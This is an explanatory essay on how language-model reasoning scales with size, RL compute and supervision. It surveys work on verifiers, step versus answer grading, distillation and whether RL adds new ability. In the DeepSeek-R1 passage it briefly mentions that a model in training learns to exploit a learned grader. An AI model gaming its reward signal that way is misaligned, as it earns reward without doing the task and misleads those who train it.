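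| Parameters | Learning efficiency k | Reduction in error from 10× RL compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
| No limit | 0.152 | 30% |

Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters doubles the benefit. Going from 32 to 72 billion adds a quarter, and all further growth could add only another fifth. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model gets through more training steps.

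As a test, Tan and colleagues predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's learning efficiency from the smaller models. The predicted line lay close to the actual training curve, with an R² above 0.99, but they give no percentage error. R² measures how much of the variation a fit accounts for and tends to be high for smooth curves, so it doesn't show how large an error a forecaster should expect. The prediction also covers only how steeply the 72-billion model improves with training, and the formula has no rule for where such a model starts.

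I would not lean on the exact saturation point either, and neither should a forecaster.

Fitting the early part of every model's training run instead puts N₀ at 13 billion. For the instruction-tuned versions, the two methods give 17 and 28 billion. The formula also has a built-in limit, so it would show saturation even if efficiency kept growing beyond 72 billion parameters, but more slowly.

The final scores kept rising with model size even though efficiency saturated. The trained base models solved 7% of the held-out problems at 0.5 billion parameters, 34% at 7 billion, 54% at 32 billion and 61% at 72 billion. These scores give a rough estimate of the exponent a, assuming that every problem takes the same number of steps and that any error makes the answer wrong. The negative log of the success rate is then proportional to the step error. This negative log falls from 2.66 for the smallest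 model to 0.50 for the largest, a factor of 5.3 for 144 times the parameters, which gives an exponent of 0.34. A power law with that exponent passes within about 15% of the values for all five models in between.

The exact match with the text-loss exponent is partly luck, since real problems vary a lot in length and difficulty. But together with the results from image-generating models, it suggests that 0.34 is a reasonable default and that summing long lists is an unusually favourable case. It also suggests that, if nothing else changed, a model would have to be hundreds of times larger to handle a chain of mathematical reasoning ten times longer.

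Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted just as well, but the limit on learning efficiency was a little over half as high as for Qwen, and the largest Llama model peaked about nine points below the largest Qwen model. Those two models were nearly the same size and received the same RL, so the gap presumably came from what the two companies had done before RL.

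Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no visible harm when the total amount of training stayed the same, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. Training improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely changed them on code and science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### The ceiling and slope of a training run

Taken literally, a straight line on logarithmic axes means that any model, however small, would end up solving nearly everything if it trained for long enough. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a curve that levels off:

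R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. With B = 2, close to the value for their recommended recipe, a model has achieved a tenth of its eventual gain at one third of C_mid and nine tenths at three times C_mid.

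The formula applies to one model and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor) to test what changes its parameters, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Performance had a higher ceiling with some choices of loss function (which turns rewards into updates), larger batches of problems, and room for longer chains of thought. Other choices, such as how they averaged and normalised the training signal or kept processors from sitting idle, mostly helped performance approach the ceiling faster. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings.

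One result should worry anybody who reads a plateau as proof that a model is too small. With a common recipe, the 8-billion model's fitted ceiling was 52%. Khatri and colleagues then raised the numerical precision of the calculations in its last layer, and the ceiling went up to 61%. The size, the problems and the rewards were the same as before. (The same fix made little difference to this model once they had improved the rest of the recipe, so the nine points aren't a general price for low precision.)

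A larger model also raised the ceiling. Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with about 109 billion total parameters and 17 billion active, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. The two models also differ in architecture, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone.

Performance early in training predicted later performance well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. For Scout, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeats of one shorter run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, so smaller differences in ceiling between recipes mean little. But the forecasts were for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and performance on those is among the easiest to forecast.

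In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted curves to its scores on a range of outside tests, then compared the forecasts with its scores after training on to step 350, nearly double the compute. Forecasts of mathematics scores and average scores held up. Coding and planning scores were much more erratic, and scores on individual tests strayed further from the forecasts than their average did.

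They also found that a curve with a ceiling and a line without one fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line, while the run with coding problems flattened out. A team partway through training may therefore have an excellent fit and still not know whether a plateau is close.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The improvements described so far have been fairly smooth, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities. If they are common, a curve fitted to small models' results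 is not much use for predicting what larger models can do.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, restate the argument in a line of algebra. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token has to be right. If L is the model's loss per token, above the part that no model could avoid, then:

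accuracy ≈ exp(−L · T)

Accuracy can jump even when the loss per token, L, falls smoothly. For a ten-token answer, halving L from 0.5 to 0.25 raises accuracy from 0.7% to 8%, and halving it again raises accuracy to 29%. A test that gives credit for each correct token would not show this jump.

If we treat each answer in GPT-3's addition test as four digits, each of which the model gets right or wrong independently, the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to error rates per digit of about 68%, 47% and 5%. The improvement then looks much less sudden, since the 13-billion-parameter model was already getting about half its digits right. But the error still fell about ninefold between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where an exponent of 0.34 would predict a factor of 2.4. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains why the ability was invisible for so long, but on these numbers it doesn't explain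 why the final improvement was so fast.

Which score matters in practice depends on the job. If every digit must be right, all-or-nothing scoring measures what the employer cares about. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within each stretch, so the benefit of a better model runs out near 100%. The other wants the agent to finish the longest task it can within some tolerance for error, and task length has no upper limit. As models improve, the first engineer will see diminishing returns while the second keeps benefiting. Either kind of improvement takes much more training compute. Using the Chinchilla exponents, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much.

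### The same teaching does not suit every size

All these comparisons treat identical training as equally good for models of every size, which is doubtful for small models. In 2025 Yuetai Li and colleagues reported that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't reliably benefit from training on a strong teacher model's long chains of thought, and often do better with shorter, simpler solutions. They called this the small model learnability gap.

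If they are right, the R1-Distill results probably overstate the benefit of size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from the long solutions of a model more than 400 times larger, and on the brackets task the smaller models often failed to give an answer. Training on solutions written for small models might have narrowed the gap, which would lower the exponent. This would not show that supervision is all that matters, because a small model that needs simpler solutions may also reach a lower ceiling when trained on them.

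Whether training data suits a model depends on more than the model's size. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one Qwen model, on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions, all written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model got worse at many things but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. They attribute the difference to how closely each model resembled the larger Qwen model before fine-tuning.

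### Knowledge wants parameters, and reasoning may want data

Using a single exponent also means treating "ability" as one thing. In 2025, Nicholas Roberts and colleagues at Meta compared which mix of model size and training data worked best for particular skills at a fixed compute budget. The best model for answering knowledge questions was larger, and trained on less data, than the best model for writing code. The difference remained after they adjusted the mix of training text. This makes intuitive sense, because a model needs room to store facts, while a procedure takes up little room once learned.

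If code is a fair stand-in for reasoning, this weakens the claim that reasoning needs larger models. Average loss partly reflects how well a model remembers facts, so a developer who uses it to choose a model's size could perhaps get the same reasoning from a smaller model with more training. But in the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues supplied all the facts in the prompt, and larger models still kept going for longer, which suggests that size helps with more than remembering facts. They suspected that larger models contain redundant circuits that cancel out one another's errors, but combining several answers from a smaller model to imitate this did not give the same gains.

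### Predicting loss, scores and new abilities

The claim that models improve predictably with size can refer to loss, average scores or particular abilities, and the evidence for each is very different.

Loss is the easiest measure to predict, as the scaling laws showed, but it is the least relevant to an employer.

Average scores in a domain that developers have trained for are the next most predictable. In the RL experiments, researchers forecast them over roughly a doubling of compute, or nearly a tripling for Scout. Tan and colleagues predicted the learning rate of a model a little over twice the size of the largest in their fit. Forecasts of automation often extrapolate by factors of a thousand or more, and none of these experiments tested a scaling curve for reasoning over that range. The experimental forecasts also apply only to a particular training recipe, so a better loss function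 or a repaired layer can make them obsolete within months.

Predicting which new ability will appear, and at what size, is much harder. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to forecasting the weather on a given day when one can only forecast the average for the season. One family of Google models improved only slightly at writing short programs as model size grew a hundredfold, then went from solving 6% of samples to 13% when size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. Researchers could in principle predict such a jump with the compounding formula, but only if they had error rates on the individual steps of the task at several model sizes. They have those rates for summing lists and tracing curves, but to measure them for designing a drug trial or running a software project, they would first have to decide what counts as a step.

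## How much model size is better supervision worth?

In the compounding-error derivation, with an exponent of 0.34, supervision that halves the error rate is worth as much as making the model 7.7 times larger. To measure this ratio directly, a researcher can train a small model with a better signal, find a larger model trained with a poorer signal that scores about the same, and divide the larger size by the smaller. The ratio depends on the test and on how poor the poorer signal was, so we shouldn't expect it to be constant. Published comparisons give ratios from about 2 to more than 50, and in some of them a larger model wrote the training data.

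### A trained checker in place of a larger model

The best-known figure comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which introduced a benchmark called GSM8K. People wrote its 8,500 problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One is to find how many cookies each of 16 people gets when they share four batches of two dozen equally. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of the problems.

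Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 7,500 worked solutions in the training set. Scores rose slowly with size. The researchers estimated, using an extrapolation they called naive, that solving 80% of the problems would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" then used the same problems to train a second model, the verifier, to judge solutions. A briefly fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. Each solution was marked right or wrong by its final answer alone, and the verifier learned to predict those marks. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. With 6 billion parameters each, the two models together did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, which is the source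 of the often-quoted "thirtyfold" figure.

The method needed no new labels, since the training problems already had answers. On small training sets, however, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised right answers before it learned to recognise good reasoning. The method also moved some of the computation from training to use. If all solutions are about the same length, writing and grading 100 of them with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the 175-billion-parameter model. Beyond about 400 candidate solutions per problem, scores fell because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

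### Grading answers or grading steps

A verifier trained on final answers also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested whether grading the steps works better. They used the same 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model throughout.

In the outcome version, Uesato and colleagues gave the model five worked examples, had it write many solutions, and trained it on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, they trained it to imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. They also trained graders to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. They trained one kind of grader on final answers and the other on the judgments of people who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

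| Model's training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

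Answer checks produced nearly as many right answers with far less labelling, but more of the reasoning behind those answers was wrong. (The last column is noisy. Depending on how one treats disagreements between raters, the 12.4% could be anything from 2% to 23%.)

The same table gives a rough idea of how much model size the supervision was worth. With five examples and no further training, the 70-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of the problems wrong by majority vote. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was also not fine-tuned, got 25.6% wrong. The best combination of training methods reduced the smaller model's error rate to 12.7%, so supervision more than made up for a roughly eightfold difference in size.

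Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much clearer advantage for grading steps. They used harder problems (contest questions from the MATH benchmark), a stronger base model (GPT-4 before its post-training) and far more labels, with people marking about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They varied only the grader and kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. The step-trained grader scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, which is the same calculation as the compounding-error formula.

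With that grader, the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9% of the problems, compared with 63.8% using a grader trained on answers and 61.3% using majority vote.

The two graders had learned from different solutions, which makes the comparison less clear. The step-trained grader learned mostly from convincing wrong solutions labelled by people, while the answer-trained grader learned from a random sample about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment on smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. They trained every grader on the same solutions and used the large step-trained grader, instead of people, to label them. Step grading still did better at every quantity of data. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label also cut the number of labels needed for the same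 performance by a factor of about 2.6.

These results don't show how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain from better supervision, because Lightman and colleagues never compared their system with a larger model that had a worse grader. Their controlled experiment also relied on a much larger model to do the marking, as did some later work.

Human step labels did not become the standard way to train reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why R1's developers gave up on step graders for large-scale RL. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an unfinished argument is on the right track. A model in training also learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader to keep up takes more compute. The developers used fixed rules instead, such as comparing answers and running code against tests. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns about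 exploitation, but accepts that step graders help to identify which parts of a solution earned the reward.

More recent methods try to get step-level feedback without people. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with programmatic checks, derived from the kinds of input and output that each operation declares. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to reason about a solution and then predict whether its final answer is right, rewarding the grader only when the prediction is correct. Noticing a bad step makes a correct prediction more likely, so the grader gets better at judging steps that nobody has labelled. Uesato and colleagues had unexpectedly found a similar effect in graders trained on answer labels, which agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the answer labels themselves.

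### Small models with good teaching

In June 2026, Hugh Zhang used worked solutions and RL to train GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, to 24% on GSM8K. A fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored about the same, but used over 100 times as much pretraining compute.

GPT-3 is only 8 times the size of GPT-2 in this comparison. Most of the rest of the compute gap comes from training GPT-3 on far more text. The same result therefore supports both "supervision is worth 8 times the size" and "supervision is worth 100 times the compute", but an argument about larger models should use the 8. GPT-3's score also reflects the limited supervision of 2021, and the larger model would presumably pull ahead again if it were trained the same way as GPT-2. A model that scores 24% also still fails about three in four grade-school problems.

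*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) got much better results with slightly smaller models by using a strong teacher. GPT-3.5 wrote 12.3 million variations on the GSM8K training problems, each with a solution in Python, for about $3,600. Fine-tuning on these raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%. Llama 2, which is 54 times larger at 70 billion parameters but had no special training in mathematics, scored 56.8%.

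They then added a verifier, also with 1.3 billion parameters, to choose among 48 candidate solutions, and the score rose to 81.5%. On Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 trend, reaching 80% would have taken 10¹⁶ parameters. But the training method behind that trend turned out to be easy to improve, and Liu and colleagues passed 80% with 2.6 billion parameters in total, nearly four million times fewer.

However, four million is not a sensible estimate of how much model size better supervision can replace. The original trend was a long extrapolation from a few models, and 34-billion-parameter models had already passed 80% by then. The small models were also specialists, trained on millions of variations of the kind of problem in the test, whereas Llama 2 could do many other tasks.

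Larger models still did better after supervision improved. Liu and colleagues' survey of other results includes Llama 2 models fine-tuned on a dataset called MetaMath. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to 66.5%, above that of the 70-billion-parameter model without it. But the same fine-tuning raised the larger model's score to 82.3%, so a developer who can afford both a larger model and better supervision has reason to use both.

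The student overtook its teacher, GPT-3.5, only with the help of a verifier, and this is the part of the experiment that matters most for the frontier. On its own, the student scored below GPT-3.5's 77.4%, as one would expect of a model that learns by imitation. The verifier had learned from the original GSM8K problems, whose answers came from people. Before adding it, Liu and colleagues had seen that an earlier version of the 1.3-billion model got 94% of the problems right at least once in 32 attempts. The student could already produce better answers than its teacher usually gave, but it needed a check from a source other than the teacher to pick them out.

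### Copying a strong reasoner or learning from checks

The experiment with the closest match on size is in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained it in two ways. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems, with rewards for correct results. The other imitated 800,000 examples generated with R1 and had no RL at all. These are their pass@1 scores, with two smaller distilled models and R1 itself for comparison:

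| Model | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32B, RL only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1 (671B total, 37B active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

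The distilled 14-billion-parameter model beat the RL-only 32-billion-parameter model on all four tests, so copying R1 was worth at least a factor of 2.3 in size. The factor was larger on AIME, where interpolating between the distilled models suggests that one with about 4 billion parameters would have matched the RL-only model, a factor of about seven. On the science and programming tests, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored below the RL-only model.

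None of the students in the table matches R1 on any of the tests. DeepSeek reasonably concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) partly explain why copying works so well. They gave a model the beginning of a chain of thought and had it finish the problem 128 times. The share of correct finishes, which they call the potential of that beginning, often stayed flat over many steps and then jumped at a single one. Much of a problem's difficulty therefore seems to lie in a few insights. When given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning, weaker models began to solve problems they had previously failed to solve, sometimes with as little as 20% of the chain.

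That experiment supplied the reasoning at test time, without any training, but it suggests that a distillation dataset contains the key steps a large model has already searched for and found. The small model has to learn to produce similar steps, which seems to need fewer parameters than finding them unaided.

R1 had no such teacher for most of its mathematics. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from the base model using only rules that checked answers and formatting, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The later stages that produced R1 added examples and other rewards, mostly to make the model readable and more generally useful. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, has the same base and size, so comparing it with R1 shows the effect of post-training alone. R1 improved much more on mathematics, where it had more supervision, than on software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little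 RL because checking each attempt took too long. On AIME, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%.

Other evidence also suggests that a model can learn to solve easy problems without worked solutions. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) found that, starting from the same base model, RL from answer checks alone did as well on GSM8K as imitating worked solutions, with or without RL afterward.

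RL does need a base model good enough to succeed sometimes, and that depends partly on size. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive. Models of 32 billion parameters and above did improve. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* similarly says that RL for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards, because earlier ones weren't capable enough.

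The floor is not simply a number of parameters, though. DeepSeek later ran RL on another 7-billion model, one that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Zhang's GPT-2 result suggests that on easier problems, and with help from worked solutions, the floor can be lower still. (Whether the checks add an ability or draw out one that pretraining had already put there is a separate dispute.)

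DeepSeek chose that 7-billion model partly because it predated the first reasoning models, so its pretraining text couldn't have included their chains of thought. This precaution was reasonable because DeepSeek had noticed that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So even R1-Zero, the standard example of learning from checks alone, may have learned something from a stronger model.

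### Better text in pretraining

Pretraining text isn't supervision in the narrow sense, but the choice of text determines what the model learns to imitate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better selection. They took one public training recipe (architecture, optimizer and so on) and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two.

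At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was worth 12.0 times the compute, meaning that a developer with 2019 text would have needed 12 times the compute to match the score that 2025 text gave. The improvement in recipes was worth 3.7 times the compute, and the two gains were mostly independent. If a developer increases model size and data by the same factor, 12 times the compute corresponds to a model about 3.5 times larger, and 3.7 times the compute to one about 1.9 times larger.

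The experiment is small. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla-optimal model has about 300 million parameters, and by the 6ND rule, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took more than 300,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han had to score their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, which provide little evidence about long reasoning.

The advantage of better data may shrink in large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in the training text crowds out something useful. A large model has spare capacity and can perhaps separate the useful text from the junk itself. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a bigger collection of lower average quality. This affects leading laboratories more than most because, by Patel and Han's account, they train up to 100 times past the Chinchilla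 optimum.

The 3.7 probably understates the value of the recipes, too. Patel and Han argue that better architectures and optimizers mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented instability and memory shortages. A test at a fixed small budget can't measure this benefit. On this view, some of the progress in model design shows up later as an increase in scale.

### Which kinds of supervision can raise the best model?

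Supervision from people has produced a large multiple outside reasoning as well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reports that models trained with human feedback wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Sorting the size comparisons by where the supervision came from gives the following:

| Better-taught model | Larger model that it matched or beat | Size ratio | Source of the supervision |
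| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3B (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 2 70B | 54 | A stronger model |
| 14B (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 32B, RL only | 2.3 | A stronger model |
| Summarizer (OpenAI) | Imitation-trained model | 10 | People |
| 70B (Uesato and colleagues) | PaLM 540B | 8 | People and answer checks |
| 6B with verifier (Cobbe and colleagues) | GPT-3 175B | 29 | Answer checks on problems written by people |
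| GPT-2 1.5B (Zhang) | GPT-3 12B | 8 | Worked solutions and RL |

Multiplying these ratios together would be misleading, because they come from different tests and because a model that has learned from good solutions makes fewer errors for a checker to catch. None of the ratios is close to the 870 that the derivation requires for a tenfold longer task at an exponent of 0.34.

Supervision from a stronger model is a real saving for whoever trains the student, but someone has to build the teacher first. The 54 in the table depended on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already paid to build. Distilled supervision can bring a small model close to the frontier and spread an ability widely at low cost, but it can't advance the frontier by itself, because the best existing model has no stronger model to copy. The size comparison among the R1-Distill models has the same limitation, since it shows how much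 models of each size can learn from R1, which had to be built first.

People can improve even the best model as long as they have knowledge it lacks or can still spot its mistakes. The 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues collected improved a system built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. But imitating people limits how good a model can get, and *DeepSeek-R1* points out that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model would benefit from learning. People can improve a model further by grading its solutions than by writing their own, because they can often recognise a good solution that they couldn't write.

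Automatic checks have no such ceiling, since they can reward methods that nobody wrote down. They are therefore the clearest way to improve the best model without making it larger, provided the task can be checked automatically and the model succeeds at least occasionally.

Once checks have done this, distillation also becomes useful at the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a recipe behind several recent models, including DeepSeek V4. Developers train copies of one model with RL to specialise in different domains, then distil the specialists into a single final model. The extra RL makes each teacher better than the student in its own domain, without the teacher having to be larger.

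This kind of supervision uses a lot of compute. Lambert says that RL now takes more compute than pretraining on balance, much of it used to generate attempts for the checks to grade. His example is Beam, a Reflection AI model that was pretrained on about 6,100 processors for just under four weeks and then trained with RL on 10,500 for another four, which is at least 1.7 times as much processor time. A laboratory that improves its best model this way avoids the cost of a larger model, but it may need more compute for RL than for pretraining.

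## Does training on reasoning add ability, or draw out what pretraining put there?

A laboratory that spends more compute on RL than on pretraining is betting that RL can still improve models a lot. Whether that's a good bet depends on what RL does to a model. It may only raise the probability of good answers that the model could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. In that case, pretraining limits what the model can do, and developers have to scale it up once RL has brought the model close to that limit. But if RL builds abilities that the pretrained model lacked, better supervision can keep raising the limit.

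*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. In the paper's terms, RL expands the boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model (the model before RL) never would. RL improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem and the trained model does so more often.

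A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any proof. Researchers have to stop at some practical number of attempts, and much of the dispute is about what it means when a model fails within that limit.

### Better at one attempt, no better at 256

A test with ten problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k stays flat. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each of seven problems and no chance on the other three. Here are three things that RL might do to it:

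| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 7% | 46% | 70% |
| RL raises all seven problems to 40% | 28% | 70% | 70% |
| RL raises six to 50% and loses the seventh | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| RL raises all seven to 40% and an eighth from 0% to 5% | 28.5% | 74% | 80% |

The model with the best pass@1 has lost the ability to solve one problem, and only the last model can do something new. Pass@1 alone is therefore a poor way to rank the models.

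Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on models mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, using tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

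They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

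The first 150 steps of training seem to have almost entirely sharpened what the model could already do. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained only three points on new ones and lost some of its range.

To check whether lucky guesses explained the base models' success at large k, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which is consistent with its being able to write them itself.

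Distillation, by contrast, expanded the range of problems the model could solve. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL struggles to do this because there are too many possible texts to search. The model explores close to what it learned in pretraining, and when it strays further it mostly produces nonsense, which the algorithm penalises.

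This is good evidence about the RL people were doing on open models in early 2025, but weaker evidence about RL in general, since 450 steps on 2,000 problems is very little training compared with a run that uses more compute than pretraining.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Later work mostly supports the view that ordinary RL on mathematics sharpens abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team whose base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while its RL-trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run as a result.

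Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compares 20 published RL models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from, and splits the gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach is the number of problems the RL model solves that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the number the base model solves that the RL model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

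RL mostly helped models finish their answers when the starting model often ran out of tokens. On problems where RL had helped in this way at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. When the starting model had enough tokens, RL mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Solving problems that the starting model couldn't added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and only 3.5% of those solutions held up under resampling or a close reading.

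Two things limit how far this generalises. First, all 20 starting models were already reasoning models, and distillation had widened the reach of many of them before RL began. Second, physics made up very little of most of the training data, so the physics results are more a test of whether gains carry over from other subjects than of what RL can add in a subject it trains on. Still, reach was small on mathematics too.

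### How RL can build something new

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that RL can either add ability or draw out what pretraining put there. It does the latter, which is called sharpening, when answers have to be short, the training problems are narrow, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Under those conditions, the algorithm finds one successful solution and makes it more probable, so it samples that solution more often and finds fewer alternatives.

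On their account, discovery comes from chaining skills that the base model already has. Many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. If a model tries, checks and revises, longer chains end in a correct answer more often, so RL reinforces them. Eventually the model carries out much longer procedures than the base model would be likely to write. Rewarding progress within a solution also helps. When Setlur and Kumar's group did this, the trained model solved many problems that the fine-tuned model had missed in 256 attempts. Rewarding only the answer rarely led to such solutions.

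Yang's results fit poorly with part of this account. One of the 20 models comes from e3, the recipe that Setlur and Kumar use to illustrate chaining. At the length limit used in its training, that model's entire gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. A longer chain alone therefore doesn't prove a new ability, though this result doesn't rule out new procedures on mathematics or at much longer limits.

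A cleaner test teaches a model separate skills and then checks whether RL can teach it to combine them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used invented functions that transform strings and have meaningless names, so pretraining could not have covered them. The model first learned each function on its own. RL on single functions did not teach it to apply one function to the output of another, according to a post by Yuan and colleagues about the work. But RL on problems with two nested functions improved its performance on deeper nestings that it had never practised. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model already had the basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither improvement.

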